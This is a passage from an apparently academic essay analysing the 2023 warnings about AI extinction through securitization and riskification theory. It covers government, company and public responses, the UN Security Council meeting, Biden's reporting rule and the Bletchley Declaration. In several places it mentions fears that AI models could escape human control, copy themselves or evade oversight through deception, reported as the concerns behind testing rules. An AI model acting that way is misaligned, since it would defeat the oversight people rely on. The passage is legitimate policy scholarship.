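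The co-occurrence figures are more persuasive. "Regulation" appeared with "risk" 66 times and with "threat" only 7 times. For "militarization" the figures were 27 and 11. "Risk" was about three times as common as "threat" in the whole corpus, so the military passages use the two words in roughly the usual proportion, while the regulatory passages use a much higher proportion of "risk". This supports the claim that American officials and experts tend to discuss regulation in the language of risk. But passages about military uses of AI also contain "risk" more often than "threat", so the word alone does not identify a text's logic.

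### How far the coding can be trusted

The study cannot show that anyone turned to risk management in 2023. It pools texts from 2019 to 2024 and mainly contrasts a commission's report from the start of that period with a presidential order from near the end. The two could differ because of the year, the institution or the type of document. An executive order tells agencies what to do, so it will contain a lot about regulation whatever its drafters fear. A better test would compare documents of the same type, from the same body, before and after spring 2023.

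The texts are also almost all American. Britain reacted to the warnings more visibly than any other country, but the study does not cover its government. It is also a little unclear which sources the sample includes. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells say they chose CNN and the *New York Times* to represent the press, but they illustrate their findings with an article from the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* and a page from Britain's Science Media Centre.

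They report no check on whether two people would have coded the same passage the same way. This matters for a code such as "control", which could cover both a regulator's control over companies and humanity's loss of control over machines. By comparison, the researchers in Mees and Surian's project used a shared coding sheet and met regularly to keep their coding consistent.

The source of the 696 references to China is also in doubt. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells attribute the count to the commission's interim report of November 2019, but that report is only about a hundred pages long, so China would have to appear about seven times a page. The commission's final report of March 2021 has more than 750 pages and seems a more likely source. If they mixed up the reports, the percentages for the commission may also come from the later one. The commission's concern with China is obvious in both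 reports, so the error would affect the dating more than the classification.

A word count also misses what gives a policy its force, such as the executive order's reliance on a law made for national defence.

### Sunak's speech and the testing institutes

Sunak spoke about AI at the Royal Society in London on 26 October 2023, less than a week before the Bletchley summit. He said that AI could make it easier to build chemical or biological weapons and that, in the most unlikely but extreme cases, humanity could lose control of it completely. He then read out the May sentence, as von der Leyen had done in September.

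Sunak then reassured his listeners, adding that some experts thought this would never happen. His reason for acting was that the consequences would be extremely serious if it did. A speaker following the pattern of Cameron's speech on Syria would instead have said that time was running out.

This is close to Corry's account of risk politics, in which an uncertain future harm justifies precautions now. Sunak's main proposal was a permanent body of experts, the AI Safety Institute, which would test new models for risks ranging from familiar problems such as bias and misinformation to the most extreme dangers, including extinction. He also wanted an international panel of experts to report on the state of AI science.

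But he also said that Britain would not rush to regulate, because it believed in innovation and could not write sensible laws for something it did not yet understand. Weighing safety against innovation is ordinary politics in Rhinard's scheme. A precautionary government might have treated the same ignorance as a reason to restrict the technology until it knew more.

The American government announced its own safety institute on 1 November, inside the agency that sets the country's technical standards. Neither institute could stop a company from releasing a model. They could measure a danger, but measurement is useful in ordinary politics as well as risk politics, and neither government had set a margin of safety that companies had to keep.

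### Thresholds set by companies

The clearest safety margins of 2023 came from the companies. In September Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy, which sorted AI models into levels loosely based on those laboratories use for dangerous germs. The company promised to put stricter safeguards in place before a model reached a more dangerous level, and to pause training if the safeguards were not ready. It would test for dangerous capabilities each time the effective computing power used to train a model grew fourfold, to make it less likely that a model would pass a threshold unnoticed.

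OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December. It rated models from low to critical in four areas, including cybersecurity and the ability to act autonomously. The company said it would release a model only if its risk after safeguards was medium or lower, and would not develop it further if that risk was critical.

Both policies match the middle column of Rhinard's scheme better than anything governments did that year. They deal with capabilities, which make harm possible without causing it, and they require precautions before anyone has been hurt. They also contain something like an emergency measure. The company normally tests its models and carries on, but it is supposed to stop if a test goes badly. This resembles the pause the March letter's signatories wanted, except that it depends on a test result and the company itself decides whether the condition has been met.

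Company policies are a weaker example of riskification because a company can rewrite its own. Those who see riskification as a response by society may not want to count rules that no legislature has approved. Corry's theory does not strictly exclude such rules, since Lingevičius describes riskification as the work of "elites" without saying that they must hold public office. Still, applying the label to Sunak's speech, the institutes or the company policies extends Corry's theory to cases he did not discuss.

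### Riskification in the European Union

Lingevičius, by contrast, applies the concept to AI policy himself. He studied official EU documents from the Commission's first communication on AI in April 2018 until the AI Act came into force in August 2024, and interviewed people who helped make the policy. He added a fourth element to Corry's three, which is how the EU presents itself to the world, because officials everywhere were describing AI as a matter of international competition.

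He finds that the EU sorted AI into categories by how much it might harm fundamental rights and democratic government, without declaring an emergency or naming an enemy. The EU gave responsibility to regulators, standards bodies and technical experts, which allowed it to recommend its rules to other countries as neutral expertise.

His most distinctive idea is "agentic security", the ability of humans to keep control and make decisions as AI becomes more capable. He argues that EU documents treat AI as an "Other" whose growing independence could threaten humans' position at the top. The fear of losing control, which is central to the extinction warnings, therefore also appears in a much milder form in policy on rights and product rules.

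The dissertation is good evidence that the EU riskified AI, but weaker evidence about the 2023 alarm. The process it describes began five years earlier, and it identifies rights, democracy and safety as needing protection, not human survival. Lingevičius also deliberately treats the EU as a single actor with one overall position. This suits his question about what EU policy means, but it makes it harder to see whether some officials took the warnings about extinction more seriously than others.

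### Is riskification a rival to securitization or a form of it?

Corry states that the politics of risk is "not an instance of securitisation". Many who use his concept disagree. Mees and Surian treat riskification and "threatification" as different degrees of securitization. Barquet and colleagues place riskification on a scale between ordinary policymaking and full securitization. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells use the term "risk-based securitization", which reflects the same view.

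If they are right, riskification need not exclude the other readings of 2023. Governments could have accepted part of the claim that AI endangered humanity but chosen risk management over emergency measures, which would make the year both an incomplete macrosecuritization and a riskification.

The difference would matter if the danger grew. Suppose a testing institute found that a new model could help terrorists make a biological weapon, and ministers wanted to seize the data centre that ran it. On the scale view, they would only be going further in the same direction, whereas on Corry's view they would be changing to another kind of politics and would have to make a new case to the public that survival was at stake. An observer could check whether the ministers relied on the institute's existing mandate or asked for new emergency powers.

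No such test took place in 2023, so the dispute about that year is about definitions. Corry's version is more useful for comparing the three readings because it distinguishes a permanent testing institute from an unfinished emergency. But it requires an analyst to classify each policy as either riskification or securitization, and the company policies are partly both because they build a pause into routine testing.

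Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells hope that risk management will be a stage on the way to ordinary politics. The Dutch case gives some reason to doubt this, because it shows that a lasting danger can keep its special status for a long time. Dutch flood policy still has its special law and fund instead of competing with other spending every year.

### Were governments already managing AI risks?

One can accept Corry's account of risk and still object that the policies of 2023 had little to do with the alarm, because much of the risk management already existed. In January 2023, two months before the first letter, the American standards agency published an AI Risk Management Framework that Congress had ordered in a law passed at the start of 2021. Before releasing GPT-4 in March, OpenAI had let outside researchers test whether the model could copy itself and acquire resources.

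The EU's AI Act is the clearest case. In *Regulating Uncertainty*, Carey (2025) notes that the Commission proposed it almost two years before ChatGPT appeared, and that it builds on the EU's rules for product safety. The Act treats AI somewhat like a lift or a medical device, so it looks like ordinary regulation, even though the word "risk" appears throughout.

But the Act changed during the negotiations. According to Carey, legislators had to accommodate models that could do many different tasks, and late in the process they added a category for those posing "systemic risk". A model belongs in it if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and the law also uses a threshold of computing power. A company whose model crosses the threshold can argue to the Commission that the model does not belong in the category.

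This is more precautionary than ordinary product regulation, because officials do not have to show what harm a model would do and the company has to argue for an exemption. Carey criticizes the category because he thinks legislators used "systemic risk" as a stand-in for their own uncertainty and left the companies to decide much of what it means. His criticism fits Corry's account of risk politics, because the law deals with a condition that might make harm possible before anyone can say which harm.

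It is less certain that the warnings about extinction produced the change. Carey attributes it mainly to the release and rapid spread of ChatGPT. The EU's member governments had also agreed on draft rules for general-purpose AI by 6 December 2022, a week after ChatGPT's release and before the March letter. If they would have added the stricter category without the warnings, ChatGPT's popularity did more than the alarm to riskify AI in Europe.

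Earlier policies do not by themselves refute the riskification reading. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells list existing regulatory tools among the things that encourage risk-based securitization, since officials facing an unfamiliar danger tend to use the procedures they already have. But the earlier policies do make "turn to risk management" a misleading description of what happened in the EU and the United States, where officials were managing AI risks before the alarm began. There, the alarm could at most have added more extreme dangers to the risks officials were already managing.

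Britain is different because its government turned an existing taskforce towards safety during the months of the alarm. Even there, other motives may also have influenced the decision, including the government's wish to host an international summit and to give Britain a role that neither Washington nor Brussels had taken.

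## Failed securitization and the audiences of 2023

American and European officials were managing AI risks before the first open letter appeared, so a sceptic can ask what the alarm achieved. One answer is that its intended audiences rejected it, and AI policy went on much as it would have anyway.

### Why failure is hard to define

Scholars of securitization have mostly studied successful cases. Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde wrote in 1998 that they were mainly interested in moves that worked, because these show what security currently means. Ruzicka (2019), in *Failed Securitization*, argues that this preference has distorted the field. A scholar who studies only successful speeches cannot tell what made them succeed, because failed speeches may have had the same features. Ruzicka also suspects that the preference makes the language of security look more powerful than it is. Nobody has counted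 the failures systematically, so they may be rare or the usual result.

Salter, a political scientist at the University of Ottawa, complains that securitization theory has no coherent model of failure. The Copenhagen School gave three reasons why a securitizing move might fail: the speaker puts the warning badly, the issue is hard to present as a security threat, or the audience rejects it. Ruzicka adds that the speaker may lack authority. One of his examples is the Ebola epidemic of 2014, when many Liberians distrusted their government so deeply that they disbelieved its warnings about a plainly real danger.

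An audience can also refuse in several ways. Ruzicka expects opponents to answer that the issue raised is not a security issue, that the real security issue is something else, or that other dangers must come first because resources are limited. Ruzicka also expects some to ignore the argument and call the speaker ignorant or incompetent.

People gave all of these answers in 2023, and giving one did not mean agreeing with the rest. It therefore helps to ask whether each audience rejected the threat, the measure, the speaker or the priority the speaker claimed for the threat.

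### Whose acceptance counts

An audience's refusal matters only if the speaker needed its support. *The Audience in Securitization Theory* calls the audience the part of the theory that most needs development.

In a 2005 article, Thierry Balzacq distinguished moral support from formal support. Moral support is broad agreement, often from the public, that the speaker is right about the danger. Formal support is a decision, such as a vote in parliament, by a body that can authorize the measure. A government usually wants both, but only formal support gives it the power to act.

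Roe (2008), in *Actor, audience(s) and emergency measures*, used the distinction to study Britain's decision to join the invasion of Iraq in 2003. The public could give moral support to the claim that Iraq was a security matter, but Parliament's formal support for the extraordinary means mattered more. Roe calls the two steps "identification" and "mobilization". An audience can therefore agree that a threat exists and still reject the means proposed to deal with it. The House of Commons voted for war by 412 to 149, a month after hundreds of thousands of people had marched against it in London.

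Salter divides audiences further. His chapter in *Securitization Theory*, a volume that Balzacq edited in 2011, distinguishes popular, elite, technocratic and scientific settings, in which people expect different kinds of argument. He then replaces the single question of success or failure with four:

- Do people discuss the issue as a matter of politics?
- Do they accept that the threat is existential?
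- Do they accept the proposed solution?
- Does the securitizing actor receive new or emergency powers?

His main case is Total Information Awareness, an American programme to search personal records, from card purchases to medical prescriptions, for signs of terrorist plots. The Pentagon's research agency began to fund it in January 2002, and the defence secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, approved it despite a review committee's reservations. Librarians, privacy groups and civil libertarians then campaigned against it, and in July 2003 the Senate stopped its funding. The opponents accepted that terrorists threatened the country but rejected the programme as a response.

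An argument that works in one setting can also do harm in another. In 2003 the Pentagon planned a market in which experts would bet on political events in the Middle East. Economists defended it by arguing that such markets often forecast better than individual experts. When two senators publicized the plan, newspapers called it grotesque, and officials cancelled it within a day. The economists' detached language had persuaded the Pentagon, but it made the scheme look callous once the plan was public.

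Salter's last question is stricter than the Copenhagen School's test. Its members require only enough acceptance to make emergency measures possible, while Salter requires an actual change in official language, budgets or policy.

### Floyd's definition without an audience

Floyd (2016), in *Extraordinary or ordinary emergency measures*, drops the audience's approval from the definition of successful securitization. For Floyd, securitization succeeds when someone identifies a threat that justifies a response, that person or a subordinate acts differently, and whoever acts cites the threat as the reason. The threat need not be existential and the action need not be extraordinary.

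She also argues that only securitizing actors, people who can act on the threat themselves or order others to, can make a securitizing move. Everyone else makes "securitizing requests". By this definition, the scientists who signed open letters in 2023 were making requests, and the question is whether anyone in power took them up.

Floyd calls a securitization successful if the process is completed, whether or not it makes anyone safer, so a securitization can fail even though its warning worked. Suppose a government threatens to close the data centres of any company that keeps training larger models, and all the companies stop. The government has not had to carry out its threat, so Floyd would say that the securitization failed.

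Floyd's definition is otherwise easy to meet. Sunak named extinction among the risks of AI, set up an institute to test for dangerous capabilities and justified it by those risks. That satisfies all three of her conditions, though she was not writing about AI. Critics can object that her definition makes securitization hard to distinguish from ordinary politics. She replies that this is a problem only for scholars who think they know better than practitioners what security means. Her answer is consistent, but it does little to explain why nobody stopped training larger models.

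### The campaign against killer robots

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots shows that alarm can spread widely without producing the measure campaigners want. Non-governmental organizations formed it in October 2012 to seek a pre-emptive ban on fully autonomous weapons, which can select and attack people without a human decision. Solovyeva and Hynek (2023), in *When stigmatization does not work*, count almost two hundred member organizations and more than twenty Nobel Peace Prize laureates among its supporters, as well as thousands of experts and many governments.

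After ten years there was still no treaty banning or even regulating the weapons. Campaigners against landmines, cluster munitions and blinding lasers had each won a treaty in much less time.

Solovyeva and Hynek call the problem "over-securitization". The campaigners widened their coalition and made the public feel less secure, expecting a ban to follow. But autonomous weapons are unusually hard to define. A landmine kills without anyone deciding to fire it, and Israel's Harpy drone can circle for hours before selecting a radar to destroy. The campaigners needed a simple message, so they blurred such distinctions and drew on science fiction. The association with *The Terminator* made the whole campaign easier for opponents to dismiss.

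This explanation is plausible but probably incomplete. A government that expects autonomous weapons to win battles has a reason to oppose a ban, however carefully campaigners define the weapons. The earlier successes also look limited, because campaigners won treaties on landmines and cluster munitions that the strongest military powers, the United States, Russia and China, never joined.

It is not clear that the campaign against killer robots failed. Governments have held regular talks on the subject at the United Nations since 2014, and in December 2023 the General Assembly voted 152 to 4 to ask the Secretary-General for a report on it. The campaigners did very well on Salter's first question, whether the danger is discussed, but made no progress on his third, whether the proposed measure is accepted.

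The AI warnings of 2023 had some of the same weaknesses. Many people first met the idea of hostile machines in films, and there was no agreed way to tell whether a system was "more powerful than GPT-4". But the people who wanted a pause had one advantage, because a handful of companies could have begun one immediately without a treaty.

### The case for rejection

The argument that 2023 was a failed securitization rests on how audiences responded. The people who raised the alarm wanted a halt to the training of larger AI systems, or binding limits on it, because they believed human survival was at stake. They could not impose this themselves. They needed companies to stop voluntarily or governments to make them, and support from other researchers and the public would have made either more likely. But none of these audiences accepted both the threat to survival and an extraordinary measure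 against it, so the move failed if securitization requires both.

No published work seems to defend the reading of the 2023 alarm as a failed securitization. The reading combines theories of the audience, most of which predate ChatGPT, with the record of what people did in 2023. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) comes fairly close, finding that messages about existential risk have not produced sustained mobilization, but its subject is public communication.

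The reading depends on what each audience refused, and the refusals differed.

| Audience | Threat | Measure | Speaker | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI companies | Several heads accepted it; Meta's chief AI scientist did not | Refused the pause, accepted voluntary testing | Often their own leaders | Mostly rejected in practice |
| Critical researchers | Many thought it remote or implausible | Opposed the pause; many wanted other rules | Many distrusted the companies' motives | Rejected |
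| US government | Accepted as a possibility | Adopted reporting rules, no pause | Invited them to testify and advise | Rejected in favour of a wider range of harms |
| Chinese government | Accepted a risk of losing control, in general terms | Adopted its own rules, no pause | Objected to a few countries setting the rules | Put development and equal access beside safety |
| Public | Divided | More support than opposition | Little trust in technology companies | Low |

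### AI companies

The companies refused a fairly narrow request. Struckman and Kupiec point out that it affected only the few companies that could build the largest models. In May 2023, less than two months after the signatories of the March letter had asked everyone not to train such models, Google announced that it was training one, called Gemini. When it released Gemini in December, it reported that the largest version beat GPT-4 on most standard tests.

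OpenAI is a less clear case. Altman said in April that the company was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, so it may have complied with part of the request by accident. But he did not present this as a pause, and OpenAI kept improving GPT-4. By November he was saying that work on GPT-5 had begun.

Most company heads did not reject the threat, and several had signed the May statement on AI risk. The main exception was Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, who publicly ridiculed the idea that AI would take over the world. The others accepted milder measures. In July, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI promised the White House they would let outsiders test their models before release and would share information about risks.

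OpenAI also seemed to accept the priority in part. That month it created a team to work out how to control superintelligence, and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. Jan Leike, one of the team's two leaders, resigned in May 2024 and complained that the team had been struggling to get the computing power it needed.

Company heads could order a pause themselves, so they could be securitizing actors in Floyd's sense. Anthropic's policy of stopping if its safeguards fell behind would then be a small successful securitization, because the company named a catastrophic danger, changed its procedures and gave the danger as its reason. The policy would count for much less under the Copenhagen definition, because it broke no political rule.

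### Researchers

*Top A.I. companies are getting serious about A.I. safety* (Kahn, 2023) reported in May that many AI experts thought the extreme risks outlandish and too remote to consider. Other experts took them seriously. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) cites a survey in which the median machine-learning researcher gave a 5 per cent chance that human-level AI would lead to an outcome such as extinction. Both sides could claim some support from this figure, since it means the outcome is unlikely but is still a very high risk of everyone dying.

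The first organized reply to the pause letter came within days from Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who had written a well-known critique of large language models. They objected that the signatories had passed over harms that AI companies were already causing, including the exploitation of workers and the concentration of power. They rejected the threat the letter described, the priority it gave that threat and the pause it proposed, but they called for regulation that would force companies to be open about their data and models.

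A *Nature* editorial in June similarly concluded that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". *Big bang, low bar* quotes it alongside a *Washington Post* article from a week later that called the danger "purely hypothetical".

*Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023) collects the complaints on each side and warns that the two camps are partly stereotypes. Critics said the people warning of extinction had not explained how AI would kill everyone and had drawn faulty analogies with nuclear weapons. They also feared that money and talent would move away from work on present harms. Some added that rich people worry about extinction because it is the one harm from AI that would also affect them. Those worried about extinction replied that critics relied on insults, such as calling language models "spicy autocorrect", and had no sound argument that future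 systems would stay under control.

The same paper traces much of the quarrel to a disagreement about probability. People who think uncontrollable AI is almost impossible naturally see talk of it as a distraction, while those who think it likely see work on today's algorithms as futile when disaster is coming. Where this is true, researchers refused to prioritize the threat because they already didn't believe in it, and more evidence of the danger might have changed their minds.

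Another version of the objection is about whose suffering counts, so stronger evidence of a distant danger would not answer it. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* accepts that people should not dismiss existential risks entirely, but asks whose lives people have in mind when they rank these risks first. It quotes a charge that wealthy parties in the global North are "minimizing future suffering while remaining ignorant of actual suffering".

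In July, BCS, the British professional body for computing, published an open letter that described AI as a force for good and not a threat to humanity. More than 1,300 people signed. This was the plainest rejection of the threat that year, but it is weak evidence of what AI researchers thought, because the signatories also included people from business, public bodies and think tanks. They wanted Britain to lead in setting professional and technical standards, and did not oppose government action.

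Other critics questioned the speakers' motives. Andrew Ng, who co-founded the Google Brain research team, told the *Australian Financial Review* in October that big technology companies were spreading the fear of extinction to win regulation that would hurt their competitors. If he was right, there was good reason to distrust the companies' proposals, but the danger could still be real, and his criticism did not apply to the many academics who had signed the same statement.

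### The US government

When asked in April whether AI was dangerous, Biden said that it remained to be seen but that it could be. In July, Amodei and Bengio both told a Senate committee that AI systems might escape human control. Amodei said that some people worried about a threat to humanity as a whole, and Bengio warned that a loss of control could be possible within a few years.

Wasil and Durgin (2024), in *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, quote this testimony along with later statements from members of Congress. In 2024 Representative Don Beyer said that even a one-in-a-thousand chance of humanity ending was too serious to ignore. That year, four leading senators asked congressional committees to work out how likely artificial general intelligence was and how large its risks might be. These statements show that some people with formal power took the threat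 seriously enough to want it studied, but not how common such views were, because Wasil and Durgin looked only for statements that acknowledged extreme risks.

Vice President Kamala Harris gave the clearest statement of the administration's priorities in London on 1 November, as the Bletchley summit opened. She agreed that AI might endanger humanity's existence and said this demanded global action, but argued that other threats demanded it too. If a faulty algorithm cost an old man his health insurance, she asked, was that not existential for him? She wanted governments to deal with the full range of harms.

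Harris accepted the threat but refused to put it first. She applied the word "existential" to one man losing his insurance, which made extinction one serious harm among many. Biden's executive order reflects the same view, since it covers privacy, civil rights, consumers and jobs as well as dangerous models. This refusal is serious in the Copenhagen School's terms, because securitization means putting survival before everything else.

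In September 2023, Stuart Russell proposed removing any AI system that crossed a red line from the market and fining its developer a tenth of its annual revenue. He told Fortune that the United States and Britain had "no red lines whatsoever", whereas China already had rules for generative AI. The American government never seriously considered this measure, and the reporting rule it introduced in October did not forbid companies to build anything.

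### The Chinese government

The Chinese government does not appear to have answered the March letter publicly, so its view has to be inferred from what it said and did independently of the letter. In April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership body, called for attention both to developing general AI and to preventing its risks. New rules for public generative AI services took effect in August.

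Those rules dealt mainly with other dangers. A technical standard followed in 2024. According to Wasil and Durgin, its drafters told companies to screen out material that could incite people to overthrow the socialist system, and to treat with caution any model able to deceive humans or copy itself. Fear of losing control of AI thus appeared in official documents alongside a much older concern about controlling information.

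In October China announced its Global AI Governance Initiative. It proposed testing AI systems according to their level of risk, and supported talks within the United Nations on an international institution to govern AI. Some of the people warning about AI wanted similar measures. The Chinese government also insisted that every country should have a say and share in the benefits. It opposed using technological monopolies to hold others back, and had an obvious reason to do so because the United States was restricting chip sales to China.

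China therefore did not reject the threat outright. It signed the Bletchley Declaration, which mentions "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" but not extinction. It objected mostly to the idea that a few Western countries or companies should decide how everyone would respond, so its objection was partly to the speaker. China also gave development and access at least as much weight as safety.

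Several senior Chinese scientists went further than their government. Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences asked why a future superintelligence should treat humans kindly when humans do not treat other forms of life that way. Wasil and Durgin describe scholars with such fears as an influential minority, but outsiders cannot easily tell how much influence they had.

### The public

Polls in 2023 gave different impressions depending on the question. In April, YouGov asked American adults how concerned they were about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth". Forty-six per cent were very or somewhat concerned, and 40 per cent were not very or not at all concerned. More people worried that nuclear weapons or a world war would end the human race.

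In a Pew Research Center survey in the summer of 2023, 52 per cent of respondents said the increased use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited, 10 per cent said it made them more excited than concerned, and most of the rest felt both equally. This is evidence of unease, but not necessarily of a fear of extinction, because someone annoyed by automated customer service could give the same answer.

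In a July YouGov poll for the AI Policy Institute, a group that campaigns for tighter rules, 70 per cent of American voters agreed with the claim in the May sentence. Such agreement is easy to give because the sentence includes no call for sacrifice.

The measure also had considerable support. When YouGov asked in April about a six-month pause on "some kinds of AI development", about 60 per cent or more were in favour. Rethink Priorities, a research organization, found 51 per cent for a pause and 25 per cent against. The word "some" made it easier to agree, and respondents did not have to consider the possible downsides of a pause. Even so, more people appear to have supported a pause than worried about extinction. In Roe's theory an audience can accept a threat and refuse the measure, but many Americans seem to have done the reverse.

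Hoes and Gilardi tested how headlines about existential risk affect people's opinions. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. One group read five headlines and opening passages about AI as a catastrophic threat, another read about present harms such as bias, and a third read about benefits. A control group read none. They started from real headlines and had ChatGPT rewrite them in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences in tone would not affect the results.

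Reading a few headlines about catastrophe made people rate AI as slightly more capable of causing one. Ratings rose by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. On a ten-point scale they rose by 0.31, but this result was too uncertain to count as clear evidence after a correction for the number of tests.

All groups in the third experiment, including the one that had read about catastrophe, thought present harms more likely than existential ones. The likelihood question covered only the next ten years, so someone who expected extinction in thirty years could still give a low score. More strangely, people rated the impact of existential and present risks about equally, even though they were asked to suppose that the outcome had happened. Either they did not picture the end of humanity very literally, or a ten-point scale leaves too little room above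 a serious social problem.

The experiments also bear on the complaint that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. In the second experiment, headlines about catastrophe lowered the perceived impact of present harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, but this fell just short of statistical significance after correction, and the effect did not reappear in the larger third experiment. Hoes and Gilardi conclude that there is no consistent evidence of distraction. This is a good answer to the fear that the public would forget about bias and disinformation. But researchers were also complaining about grants, jobs and the attention of regulators, which surveys of newspaper readers cannot measure.

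*From Catastrophic to Concrete* tested messages on 1,063 respondents and found that warnings about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilize people, while existential risk came last in every demographic group. The explanations it considers include people's reluctance to think about death and the risk's lack of connection to their own lives. People may therefore find the threat believable and still do little about it.

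The tests date from after 2023, and American and British respondents do not represent the world. But in both the polls and the experiments, the public rejected the idea that extinction should take priority more clearly than it rejected the threat itself, and there is little sign that it rejected a pause. In Balzacq's terms, campaigners had some moral support for a pause but no formal support.

### What a rejected warning would not explain

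The obvious objection to calling the 2023 alarm a failed securitization is that governments do not usually hold summits and found institutes because of warnings they have rejected. Ministers who thought extinction was science fiction would have had little reason to hold an international meeting on the most advanced AI models, or to hire scientists to look for signs that a model might escape control. Britain meets Salter's requirement of actual change, since its official language, budget and policy all shifted in 2023.

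A defender of the failure reading can point to killer robots, which diplomats have discussed for years without banning. An institute that tests models is also useful to people who care only about fraud or cyberattacks, so its existence does not prove that its founders accepted the larger claim. That argument fits the American institute fairly well, since the US government was stressing a wide range of harms, but it fits the British one badly because Sunak gave extreme dangers as one of his reasons for creating it.

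Even in Britain, not everyone accepted the alarm. A House of Lords committee reported in early 2024 that fears of extinction were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from nearer dangers, though it added that it could not rule out catastrophe. Nobody had asked Parliament, which could have given formal support, to vote on a halt to training, so this report was the closest it had come to a judgement.

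The claim that securitization failed is therefore most convincing for particular demands. The call for a pause failed, since no government imposed one and no leading company announced one. The case that the extinction warning failed is much weaker, because Sunak and von der Leyen repeated it in their own speeches and Harris accepted its substance.

This also weakens the idea that the campaigners needed a better-argued letter. More Americans already supported a pause than opposed it, but ministers and company heads still had to agree, and some of those company heads had signed the warning.

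## The same events classified in three ways

Any of the three readings can look right if its supporters choose the events that suit it, so this section applies all three to the same events. It uses three official events of 2023 because their texts are public: the UN Security Council's meeting on AI in July, the rule on reporting large training runs in Biden's October order, and the Bletchley Declaration in November. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells classified Biden's order, but the labels for the other two events apply the theories to cases that the theorists did not discuss.

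### The Security Council meeting of July 2023

Britain held the Council's presidency that month, and its foreign secretary, James Cleverly, chaired the meeting. In a concept note that Security Council Report (2023) summarized, British diplomats asked how members could promote safe AI "whilst seizing the opportunities it brings" and how the UN could use AI in its own peace work. None of the questions in the summary was about human extinction.

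The three invited briefers came closer to the subject. Guterres called the speed and reach of the new technology "utterly unprecedented" and passed on its developers' warnings of possible existential risks ahead. Jack Clark of Anthropic asked governments to develop ways of testing AI systems. Yi Zeng made the boldest claim. According to the UN Security Council's official record, he said that "both near-term and long-term AI carry a risk of causing human extinction", because people had no protection against AI that exploited their weaknesses. But he asked the Council only to consider setting up a working group.

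Governments were more cautious. Mozambique's deputy foreign minister said that states should negotiate a treaty if credible evidence emerged that AI posed an existential risk. Albania's representative described people who saw a danger to civilization as "more alarmist". The American representative spoke of disinformation, bias, cyberattacks and human rights abuses. China's ambassador, Zhang Jun, wanted humankind to keep "the ability to press the pause button at critical moments" but, unlike the March letter, did not ask anyone to stop. He also attacked countries that formed "exclusive small clubs" and obstructed other countries' technological development.

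Some members doubted that AI belonged in the Council. Brazil's ambassador used the theory's own term when he warned colleagues "not to overly securitize the topic". He argued that AI was mostly a civilian technology and that the General Assembly, where every state has a seat, was a better place to discuss it. Ghana's ambassador also wanted the wider membership to be in charge. Russia's representative, Dmitry Polyanskiy, objected most strongly. He called attempts to link AI in general with threats to peace "somewhat artificial", said that experts would probably need years to assess the risks, and opposed any supranational body to oversee AI.

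The Council took no decision. It could have done much more, as it did in September 2014, when it formally declared the Ebola outbreak in Africa a threat to international peace and security, but nobody proposed a similar declaration on AI.

The main evidence for reading 2023 as an incomplete macrosecuritization is that Zeng, a scientist, warned of human extinction in the UN Security Council, and that all five permanent members took part. But no government adopted Zeng's claim, and Brazil's objection had little to do with great-power rivalry.

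The failure reading draws on Polyanskiy, who said that the issue was not a security issue, one of the answers Ruzicka expects from a hostile audience. The weakness of this reading is that no one put a measure to a vote, so members had nothing definite to reject. They also returned to the subject in December 2024, when the United States convened a meeting on AI, according to a later UN Security Council record. The president of South Korea chaired another in September 2025, where members disagreed about whether to govern AI centrally or leave it to national rules, according to CADE's *UN Security Council holds high-level debate on artificial intelligence*.

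Riskification explains the proposals well, since they were mostly for testing, early warning and accountability. It explains the venue less well, because a government that wanted only technical standards did not need the Security Council. The meeting is weak evidence for any of the three classifications. The Copenhagen School classifies a debate without acceptance or extraordinary measures as politicization.

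### The reporting rule in Biden's executive order

The order gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start collecting information from AI developers. The rule initially covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, a threshold no known model had reached, and any model trained mainly on biological sequence data with more than 10²³ (Federal Register, 2023). Companies had to report their training plans, how they protected their model weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which people try to make a model behave dangerously. Until official testing guidance existed, they had to include any tests of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or could copy itself. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report the clusters' location and computing power.

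The order's definition of a dangerous model includes models that could evade "human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation". Losing control of AI was central to the warnings of 2023, but Biden's officials listed it as one of several ways a model could endanger the United States.

The reporting rule rested on the Defense Production Act. For related rules on foreign customers who rent American computing power, Biden relied on a national emergency over cyberattacks that President Barack Obama had declared in 2015. Biden said that such attacks still posed "an unusual and extraordinary threat". That phrase comes from the emergency powers law, so it is weak evidence of how alarmed he was. But it is significant that the only provisions on large AI models to rest on a declared emergency were aimed at foreigners.

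Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells class the order as risk-based securitization rather than ordinary politics, partly because it treats AI differently from other risks that may seem less severe. Riskification explains the thresholds and the regular reports, but the rule contained no safety margin. A company could have told the government that its model made biological weapons easier to build and then released the model without breaking the rule.

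The clause on human control supports the incomplete macrosecuritization reading, but the order's focus on protecting a nation and not humanity counts against it. Nobody had to stop training models, which supports the failure reading. However, officials who had dismissed the warnings would have had little reason to ask companies whether their models could copy themselves.

### The Bletchley Declaration

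British officials circulated a draft of the declaration on 16 October, two weeks before the summit. Fortune (2023) quoted its warning of "significant, even catastrophic, harm" from the "most dangerous capabilities" of advanced models. The final text, the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), describes the harm as "serious, even catastrophic" and attributes it to the models' "most significant capabilities". The negotiators removed the word "dangerous" but kept "catastrophic" and the statement that such harm could be unintentional.

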